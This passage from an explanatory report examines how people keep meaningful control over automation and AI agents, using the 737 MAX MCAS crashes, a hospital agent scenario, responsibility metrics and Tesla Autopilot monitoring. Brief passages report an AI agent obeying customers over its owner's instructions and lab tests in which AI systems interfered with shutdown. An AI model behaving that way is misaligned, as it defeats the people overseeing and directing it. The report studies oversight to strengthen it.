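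They concede that the distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Quality inspectors at a factory can count as overseers of an automated production line, or as part of a larger process that controls what leaves the building. The distinction is still useful because an organisation can have a lot of oversight and very little control. For example, a hospital committee that reviews all of last month's doses can change the rules for next month, but it can't stop a patient from getting the wrong dose tonight.

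### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the pilots struggled with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), an automatic function that kept pushing the nose down. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. MCAS was simple automation, not AI, but the flight recorders show almost second by second what happened when the pilots tried to overrule it.

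MCAS lowers the nose when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. It does this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a false angle. The pilots had several ways to respond:

| Control | What it did | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose when the pilots pulled | The further MCAS moved the stabiliser, the harder they had to pull |
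| Electric trim switches | Moved the stabiliser back and interrupted MCAS | MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go |
| Cutout switches | Cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, which stopped MCAS | The pilots had to recognise the fault first, and they lost electric trim too |
| Hand wheel | Moved the stabiliser without electric power | It was slow, and hard to turn at high speed |
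| Flaps | Kept MCAS off while they were extended | The Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing this |

The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned it. The left and right sensor readings differed by 21 degrees, but the pilots saw no warning of this disagreement, because Boeing's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Early in the flight the crew extended the flaps again, and MCAS stayed off for about two and a half minutes. It started again as soon as they retracted the flaps.

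Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew countered it with the trim switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the recording ended about a minute later.

The same aircraft had the same fault the night before, with a different crew. After three nose-down movements, that captain used the cutout switches to cut the power. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the movements returned almost immediately, so he cut it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and they had a checklist for that. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who had noticed the aircraft diving.

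The crew of the flight that crashed had the same cutout switches but didn't use them because they never identified the problem. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators found that the designers' assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". A control that depends on a correct diagnosis isn't much of a safeguard if the designers withhold the information needed to diagnose the problem.

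After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines about the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used them. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) recounts that the first officer twice suggested using the switches, the captain agreed, and they probably moved them about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. Five seconds later, MCAS issued another nose-down command, but the stabiliser didn't move.

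By then, however, MCAS had moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, on a scale where about 4 is neutral and lower numbers push the nose down. The captain had brought it back only to 2.3. The pilots had to pull with 80 to 110 pounds (36 to 50 kilograms) of force to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The cutout switches had also disabled the electric trim, which was the easiest way to move the stabiliser back.

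About two and a half minutes later the electric trim was working again, so one of the pilots had presumably turned the power back on. Five seconds after the pilots' last nose-up input, MCAS moved the stabiliser down to 1 unit, and the recorders stopped within half a minute.

Investigators disagree about how responsible the pilots were. The NTSB (2023) criticised the Ethiopian investigation for giving too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the accident, but reports that some people involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance played an even greater role.

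The aircraft's speed illustrates the dispute. The engines ran near take-off power for most of the flight, and the aircraft exceeded its 340-knot limit. If the pilots had reduced power, the forces on the controls would have been smaller. But the same faulty sensor had stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, and according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the pilots received no explicit alert about this.

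Taking 38 seconds to diagnose a fault and act on it doesn't seem slow, particularly with false warnings going off. The pilots' order stopped MCAS but couldn't reverse the stabiliser movement it had already caused. If they had used the switches before the stabiliser moved so far, or trimmed it back first, the same order might have been enough.

### How AI agents lose instructions

AI agents create more ways for an order to fail, because they work through long tasks, divide them up and act on other systems as they go.

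Suppose the doctor asks an agent to tidy up three years of medication records and to check with her before it deletes anything. The language model behind the agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task outgrows that limit, the software may summarise or drop older material, which includes her instruction. If the summary keeps "remove duplicate records" but leaves out "ask first", the agent may start deleting records without asking. It may have followed her instruction for the first hour, so a check at the start would have found nothing wrong.

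An agent may also pass parts of the work to other agents, with a short description of what each should do. If there are ten sub-agents and each description has an independent 95% chance of including the instruction to ask first, the chance that all ten receive it is about 60%. Telling the main agent to stop may not stop the others unless somebody has built the software to pass the order on.

When an action is irreversible, a command to stop can come too late even if the agent obeys it perfectly. If the agent deletes records, the hospital may be able to restore them from a backup. But if it is sending 40 patients a message with the wrong dose and the doctor stops it after 30, those 30 patients still have the wrong instructions.

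Corrections can fail even when they arrive in time, as the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often found. Other people may also be giving the agent instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude try to run an office vending machine at a profit. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes at a loss. It also proposed to deliver products in person. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

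Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results at its own offices improved substantially, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. In both places, customers' requests conflicted with the owner's order to make money, and the system often did what the customers asked. These were informal demonstrations with models from 2025, so they can't show how often current agents would fail this way, but they suggest that anyone who gives an agent a task should ask who else can give it orders.

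Researchers have also reported laboratory tests in which AI systems interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Stopping, undoing and limiting

Engineers who design human-machine teams often look for observability, predictability and directability, which mean that people should be able to see what the system is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. MCAS did badly on all three for the Lion Air crew. No message showed that it was active, and nobody had told the pilots that it could restart five seconds after they let go of the trim switches. The only switches that disabled it for good also disabled their electric trim. Displays that show a system's plans can help people observe and predict it, but people also need working controls to direct it.

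A stop function has to work even if the agent doesn't comply. If the doctor types "stop" into a chat window, her message goes to the same model that already lost or misread her earlier instruction. Cutting off the agent's access to the records works regardless of how the model interprets her message. The stop function has to reach every sub-agent and work quickly. If an agent deletes 20 records a second and takes 15 seconds to stop, it will delete another 300 after the order.

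Stopping isn't always safe. A patient may need the insulin that a stopped pump no longer delivers, and an agent that halts halfway through moving records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. The safest way to stop can also depend on how the system is being used. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which doesn't work if the car is carrying only children. If a car instead pulls over and waits for instructions, somebody has to notice that it has stopped.

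Undo functions can reverse damage that an agent does before it stops. The hospital's software could keep deleted records for 30 days and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, so that the doctor could recover both. Keeping the records requires storage, and the ten-minute wait would be unacceptable for an urgent message. The Ethiopian crew needed both a way to stop MCAS and an easy way to move the stabiliser back. The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also took away the easy way to move the stabiliser.

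The hospital can prevent some failures without relying on anyone to react if it limits an agent's permissions to its task. An agent that can only read records and mark duplicates can't delete anything, even if it loses the instruction to ask first. Permissions should expire when the task ends, and a sub-agent should never have more access than the agent that started it. Boeing's redesign of MCAS imposed similar limits. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once for each steep-angle event, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

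Narrow permissions can add to approval fatigue, because the agent has to ask for approval more often. Permissions are also crude, since an agent allowed to email patients can still email them bad advice. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits set in advance are enough by themselves only if designers can formally describe the system and every relevant situation. Engineers can do that for a fuel injector, but probably not for an agent that handles whatever arrives in a doctor's inbox.

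### Giving orders in advance

When a system will have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, a person can decide beforehand what it should do. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer say so. A doctor could write a similar directive telling the insulin pump to stop if blood sugar falls below 5, call a nurse, and not restart until the nurse approves. The doctor would have time to think about the directive, but she would have to foresee the situations in which the pump will follow it.

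She also has to make sure the system has understood her. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe how the US Army does this with people. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their part, including risks and timing, and the commander can correct them. Madison and colleagues partly blame a lack of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a unit of US Marines.

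An AI agent could give a back briefing before a long task. If it told the doctor that tidying the records meant deleting everything over a year old, she could correct it before it deleted anything. But a correct briefing at the start doesn't guarantee the agent will still follow the instruction three hours later. The military evidence also comes from people, who can usually remember the commander's intent after a long day.

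Advance orders suit some situations much better than others. For military systems, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, set out five patterns of control and the conditions that each one needs:

| Pattern | How people control the system | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
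| Real-time control | One person gives orders, and the system responds at once | Good situation awareness, a reliable connection, and events slow enough to follow | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people share control | Complete awareness across the team, even if each member has only part of it, and good communication | A Reaper drone, whose team includes a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence analyst |
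| Prior control | A person prescribes the actions in advance | A predictable environment, and a person who can foresee what might happen in it | The Harpy, a weapon that searches for a certain type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it |
| Goal-based control | A person sets a goal, and the system chooses the actions | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions | A navigation system that plans a route |
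| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust, people who stay ready to step in, and machines that are capable of teamwork | Soldiers and robots searching a building |

Real-time control is impossible if there is no connection, if radio signals would reveal the system to an enemy, if events move too fast, or if there are too many machines to direct. Unless there is a compelling reason of this kind, van Diggelen and colleagues recommend the simpler patterns at the top of the table. The later ones require more sophisticated systems and make it harder to say who is responsible.

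Prior control can fail even if the system does exactly what it was told. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone that photographs a village on a route chosen to avoid the village's sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession that the operator hadn't foreseen, the operator may no longer have meaningful control. Their Harpy example also seems debatable. If a ceasefire begins an hour after launch and nobody can recall the weapon, the operator's original decision still takes effect and she can't act on her new one.

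The doctor who asks an agent to tidy up her records is using goal-based control, so she needs to know what the agent is likely to treat as a duplicate. Van Diggelen and colleagues require only an understanding of how the system behaves, not of the model's internals. They think goals such as winning a battle are too ambiguous for this kind of control. When they wrote, they judged that human-machine teaming was not yet feasible. Their patterns come from theory, not experiments, and they admit that choosing these five from 27 possible combinations may seem somewhat arbitrary.

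### Testing whether orders take effect

The most direct test is a drill. The hospital could have an agent and several sub-agents work on a copy of the records, then signal a staff member without warning to stop the agent. It would record whether everything stopped, how long that took, and how many actions the agents completed after the order. The slowest result matters more than the average. If the agents stop in 2 seconds in 19 drills but take 5 minutes in the twentieth, the average of about 17 seconds hides the dangerous failure.

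After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% level of confidence. The hospital would need about 60 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. It should also test smaller corrections, such as telling the agent an hour into the task to leave children's records alone, and check whether the agent is still complying an hour later.

The person in the drill should be as busy as she would be on the ward. Air traffic controllers gave the Lion Air crew eight changes of heading while the first officer searched for the right checklist and read through it, even though the crew had reported a flight control problem. Madison and colleagues describe army exercises in which a unit's staff face a live opponent free to choose his own tactics. A hospital could give the doctor other patients to look after and start the drill when she is away from her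 computer.

A reviewer can sample instructions from logs of ordinary work and note whether the agent followed each one, ignored it or did something different, and how long it took. Cases where a user repeated the same instruction several times are easy to find and probably worth checking first. The reviewer should use the record of the agent's actions, not the agent's own summary. Deciding whether the agent complied takes judgement, since two reviewers may disagree about what "tidy up" was supposed to include.

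The log should also record successful overrides. After the Lion Air aircraft landed safely the night before the crash, its captain reported three warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or his use of the cutout switches. The engineers who checked the aircraft overnight and the next crew therefore had no written record of what had worked.

Finally, a doctor may have a working override but be afraid to use it. The hospital can ask staff in a confidential survey whether they have ever accepted a recommendation they thought was wrong, and why. It can then compare their answers with how it treated past mistakes. Suppose managers demanded an explanation for eight of the last ten errors that followed an override, but for only one of the last ten that followed the system's advice. Staff would have good reason to be afraid, and a better override button would not help until the hospital changed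 how it assigns blame.

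## How can a team tell that the person is no longer deciding?

Suppose two doctors each sign 1,000 of the dosing system's recommendations in a month. Both change the dose in 2% of cases, and their patients do equally well. The first doctor works out every dose herself and nearly always gets the same answer as the system. The second approves whatever is on the screen and changes a dose only when a nurse complains. The hospital can't distinguish them using its usual records of signatures, override rates and patient outcomes.

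### How much of the outcome comes from the person?

One way to measure a person's part is to ask how well somebody could predict the final decision from the automation's output alone. If the prediction is always correct, the person's presence made no difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this into a formula:

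human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the automation's output, which in the full model includes everything it measured, inferred and recommended. Z is the action that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before the automation's output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known.

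Suppose the dosing system only recommends giving or withholding a blood thinner, and recommends each for half of the patients. If the doctor always follows it, the recommendation settles the outcome and no uncertainty is left, so her share is 0. If she follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it goes, the final decisions still split evenly and H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left once we know the recommendation is

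−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so her share is 0.47. Other rates give these results:

| How often she follows the system | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |

A share of 0.47 means that 47% of the uncertainty about what happens to a patient remains after we know what the system recommended, not that she decided 47% of the cases.

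Douer and Meyer used the model to predict a perfectly rational operator's share when working with an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has the final word on every attack. In their main example, the operator's share fell below 20% once the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and was close to 0 once it was more than three times as good. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since the operator had the same formal authority throughout.

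The operator's share depended on how the operator and the designers weighed mistakes, as well as on skill. With a system three times as good, the share was under 10% when their weightings were similar, but 40% to 50% when they were very different. An operator who considers a wrongful attack far worse than the designers did has a good reason to overrule even an accurate system.

A low share is therefore not a fault in itself. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) stresses that the model gives the share a rational person would have, and that real people may behave differently. A hospital could compare a doctor's actual share with the one the model gives. If a rational doctor with her skills would have a share of 0.4 and her actual decisions give 0.05, she is probably relying on the system too much. If both figures are near 0, the hospital has given her a job in which she has little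 to add.

Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a job like that in a dairy factory. For one common type of fault, the automation was so much more capable than the operator that the best policy was always to follow it. The operator's share of responsibility was therefore zero. In laboratory tests reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's measured shares and with how responsible they felt.

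### A high share can come from guessing

The formula counts every departure from the system's advice, whether or not the person had a reason for it. Suppose the system is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and two doctors each overrule it 100 times, 50 for each of its two recommendations. Both doctors have a share of 0.47. The first overrules it in 80 cases it got wrong and 20 it got right, so 960 patients get the right treatment. The second picks 100 cases at random, and the system will have been wrong in about 10 of them, so about 820 patients get the right treatment.

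A low share can also mislead. The careful doctor at the start of this section, who works out every dose herself, would score almost as low as her colleague who reads nothing, because both nearly always agree with the system. The model measures what a person adds to the outcome beyond what the automation would have supplied, not whether she decided on reasons she could assess. Even a doctor who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because her decisions could be predicted perfectly from the system's recommendations.

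The score is also unreliable when there are few decisions. If a doctor follows the system in all 20 of her cases, her measured share is 0. But as with 20 successful stop drills, the true rate of departures could still be 14%, and her share would then be 0.58. The formula also assumes that her behaviour is stable, so a hospital shouldn't pool her first week with her sixth month.

Douer and Meyer's original model also leaves out time. It assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who must veto an attack to stop it, although these jobs are very different when the deadline is short. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, by Saad and Meyer, extends the approach to decisions in which conditions change over time.

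For these reasons the measure needs a test of judgement beside it. The simplest is to check how often the person's departures were correct, using past cases with known answers. For a single decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a score for how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew at the time:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

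The value of each action is the benefit the person could expect from it minus the drawbacks. A doctor who picks the best action scores 1, even if the patient later does badly. If the best dose had an expected value of 8 and she chose one worth 7, she scores about 0.37. If the hospital had doubled every number on its scale, the same choice would score about 0.14, so the hospital has to fix the scale before looking at anyone's decisions.

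Douer and Meyer also propose a way to estimate whose information a decision rested on. Suppose the chance that a patient is bleeding is 30% based on the doctor's own examination, 90% based on the system's data alone, and about 80% based on both. Because the combined figure is much closer to the system's, their formula gives the doctor a share of about 0.2. This benchmark assumes that the doctor combines the evidence perfectly, and it is much harder to establish what a particular doctor believed when she signed.

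### How one threat leads to another

If these tests suggest that a doctor has stopped deciding, the hospital has to find out why, and the most visible problem may be the result of an earlier one. Suppose the hospital gives doctors less time to review each recommendation. To save time, a doctor stops opening the kidney results. After a few hours, she no longer knows which patients' kidney function is changing, and these are the patients for whom the system is right only 77% of the time. She can't tell which doses to check more carefully, so she accepts them all.

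In the log, this looks like too much trust. The hospital might send her on a course about the system's weaknesses, but that wouldn't help much, because she wouldn't know which of tonight's patients it applied to. Trust can also cause the shortage of time. A doctor who trusts the system skips the chart and finishes early, so her manager gives her more patients, and then she runs short of time.

Dated logs can help separate these two explanations. If time per case fell in March and chart openings fell in April, haste probably came first. An experiment gives better evidence. The hospital can give the doctor several sets of past cases, equally difficult and with the same number of planted errors, and change one condition at a time. If she opens the charts again and catches the errors when the deadline is removed, haste was the likely cause. If she still leaves the charts closed, the hospital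 should look at her trust in the system. The hospital should also vary the order of the conditions, because participants in Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine experiment kept their fast habits after the time pressure ended.

Changing one condition at a time can fail to reveal the cause when two threats combine. Suppose the doctor catches 6 of 20 planted errors under normal conditions, 8 with more time, and 8 with the latest kidney results displayed prominently. She may still catch 16 with both changes, because she needs the results to see the problem and the time to work out a new dose. If single changes have little effect, the hospital should try them in pairs.

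For each threat, one test separates it reasonably well from the others:

| Threat | Test | The threat is probably present if |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat a similar case with no deadline | She now catches the error |
| Expertise | Give her a similar case with all the facts, no deadline and no AI | She still gets it wrong |
| Situation awareness | Tell her the patient's current condition and change nothing else | She now catches the error |
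| Trust | Show her the system's record for this type of patient | She changes how often she accepts its advice |
| Bias | Show the advice before her own answer in half the cases and after it in the rest | Her final answers differ between the halves |
| Command | Have her enter a different dose and follow it to the pharmacy | The pharmacy receives the system's dose |

It makes sense to start with the command test because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the doctor's judgement. The other tests overlap a little. A doctor with no deadline may use the time to look up the patient's condition, so better awareness could partly explain a success on the test that removes the deadline.

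### Monitoring the person

These tests happen only occasionally, but a person can stop deciding in the middle of an ordinary shift. Researchers have tried to detect this as it happens, using three kinds of signal. Gaze tracking records where the person is looking. Sensors for heart activity or blood flow in the brain pick up signs of mental effort. Behaviour logs record what the person opens, types and approves.

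Gaze, heart rate and logs can each mislead. The breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment looked at the cancers the AI had missed about as often as they did without the AI, but still failed to report many of them. A racing heart may come from a difficult case or from climbing stairs. Logs are the least intrusive source, but an unopened chart or a ten-second approval can have an innocent explanation.

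Combining the signals should reduce these mistakes. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a method that classifies an operator's mental workload from both physiological and behavioural data, and a trial of it in a simulated surveillance task. It is unclear how accurate such classifiers are outside the laboratory. Researchers can check a classifier against the workload they set in a simulator, but they have no equally good record of when a doctor on a real ward was overloaded.

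In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that armed forces should monitor operators as well as AI systems, just as they continuously evaluate aircrew. They accept that video monitoring may not suit every military task. Their main example of what goes wrong without monitoring is Tesla's Autopilot, which is also the best-documented attempt to monitor people in daily use.

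### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla checked for supervision by measuring whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel, but AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found this check easy to fool. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these 211 crashes.

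For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In over half of the crashes, then, the driver had at least five seconds. NHTSA also examined the drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

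These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. A hand on the wheel is easy to measure, but a driver can keep it there without watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from taking part. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, drivers seem to have unknowingly switched off Autopilot's steering while the cruise control stayed on.

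NHTSA's review is good evidence that a driver can satisfy a monitoring system for some time without being ready to take over. But it only covers crashes, leaving out drivers who responded to a warning and avoided one, so it doesn't establish how often monitoring fails. It also doesn't establish whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla mostly receives crash data when airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags go off in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

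Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 and sent them a software update meant to strengthen the checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the inquiry, cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the regulator tested cars with the driver camera obscured and couldn't find that the update had changed when the warnings began.

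By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled vehicles had the update, based on totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether NHTSA has finished its inquiry into the remedy. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) omits the inquiry from a list of five open federal investigations into Tesla, but that doesn't prove it is closed. Two of the five concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA had moved one of these two to the stage that usually precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

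### Changing the division of work

Detecting overload is useful only if something then changes, for example if adaptive automation takes over some of the work. Suppose a nurse is monitoring eight insulin pumps when two patients deteriorate at once. The software could start adjusting the pumps of the four most stable patients without asking her, so she could deal with the two emergencies. When her workload fell, it would return control of the four pumps to her.

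This protects her most important decisions by taking away less important ones, but it creates a new risk because she stops following the four stable patients and the system returns them to her just after the busiest part of her night. A handover summary and a wider gap between the thresholds for taking over and handing back would help. If the software took over at a workload score of 80 and handed back at 79, small fluctuations could make it switch every few minutes. If it handed back only below 60, she would at least know for a while whether she or the software was controlling each pump.

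A system can also change the division of work depending on how reliable it is likely to be. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues describe software that monitors ships in the Canadian Arctic and estimates its own chance of being right in each case. It can act alone when its confidence is above a set level, and has less freedom otherwise. They are testing it in simulated surveillance.

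The choice of level affects both how many cases people must assess and how many mistakes go unchecked. Suppose the software handles 700 of 1,000 ships alone and is correct on about 95% of them. People then have only 300 ships to assess, but most of those are hard cases, and about 35 mistakes go through with no human check. Also, because the software learns from experts' past decisions, a high confidence score may mean only that it can predict what the expert would say, and the expert may be wrong.

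### Objections to monitoring and adaptation

Many people would resent an employer that tracked their eyes and heartbeat all day, and a hospital could later use the recordings to discipline its doctors. The hospital could monitor the work instead. It can learn a good deal from chart openings and planted errors about whether doctors check recommendations, and it could report most results for the ward as a whole. But nobody could tell from a ward average that one doctor is overloaded tonight. If a hospital does need bodily signals, it could let the doctor see them first and delete them at the end of the shift.

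False alarms are likely because overload is fairly rare. Suppose a doctor is overloaded for 30 minutes of a ten-hour shift. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 27 minutes correctly and 57 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. The hospital can accept this if a warning only leads a colleague to offer help, but not if every warning takes patients away from her.

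A harder objection to answer is that such a system decides when a person is fit to decide. Sensor readings may suggest that a doctor thinking hard about a difficult patient is overloaded, and the software would then interrupt her when her judgement matters most. If it takes the decision away from her, it causes the loss of autonomy it was meant to prevent. The automatic ground-avoidance systems in fighter aircraft have a much easier test to apply, because they assess the aircraft's path rather than the pilot's state of mind.

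The best response is probably to let people set the rules beforehand. At the start of her shift, the nurse could choose which pumps the software may take over, and she could keep a button to take them back. A more cautious design would only suggest taking over a pump and wait for her to agree, though this adds another request when she is busiest. If there are signs that the nurse can't continue, another person should decide whether to relieve her.

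### Looking for weak points before anyone uses the system

Monitoring finds problems after people have started using a system, when changing its design is expensive. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding some of these problems at the design stage. The method builds on earlier work that described a human-AI team as two loops, one for the person and one for the machine, each with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act.

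The analysts draw both loops side by side, then mark every point where one loop passes something to the other and consider how that exchange could fail. On the human side, they ask whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, rely on it too much or ignore it. On the machine side, they ask about accuracy and bias, whether the output varies when the input stays the same, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. They also ask how the system handles uncertainty and how it performs near the limits of what its designers planned for. The analysts adapt these general failures to the system at hand, then trace the causes and effects of each one.

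Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand. They trace this failure forward to its possible effects: the controller may learn to ignore the system or may follow the recommendation without understanding it. They also trace it back to two possible causes: unusual data, or a sequence that keeps changing in response to small inputs. The two causes need different repairs, but a survey of controllers' trust would reveal only the effects.

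On the ward, the same analysis might show that a tiny change in a kidney reading moves the recommended dose from 5 milligrams to 10. A doctor who sees the dose flip three times in an hour may stop reading it or accept whichever figure is on the screen. The designers could require a larger change in the reading before the dose moves, but the system would then respond more slowly when a patient is really getting worse.

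Larwood and colleagues haven't shown that the method finds more problems than ordinary safety analysis, and they leave the tracing step largely to the analyst. They also list time as a topic for future versions. A hospital could add it now by writing on the diagram how long each step takes. It would then see, before buying the software, that a doctor who needs 135 seconds to make a decision has only 60.

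## Should the person keep the decision when the AI decides better?

Giving the doctor the extra 75 seconds she needs makes sense only if her decision is better than the system's, or worth having for some other reason. By the hospital's figures, 55 more patients in every 1,000 would get the wrong dose if she decided alone than if the system did. If one wrong dose in ten causes a serious bleed or clot, letting her decide would seriously harm five or six more patients in every 1,000. Asking her to check the system's doses may not help, because she will sometimes replace a right dose with a wrong one.

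The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, keeping a physician in the loop to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

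Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who helped write the essay, have money at stake. Neal runs Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association replied by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many patients probably wouldn't, but their reluctance doesn't show whether a doctor or the model would treat them better.

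### People, AI and the two together

The objection relies heavily on a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. If doctors' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

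Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse on decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19), but this gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is better established than the gain on creation tasks.

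Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

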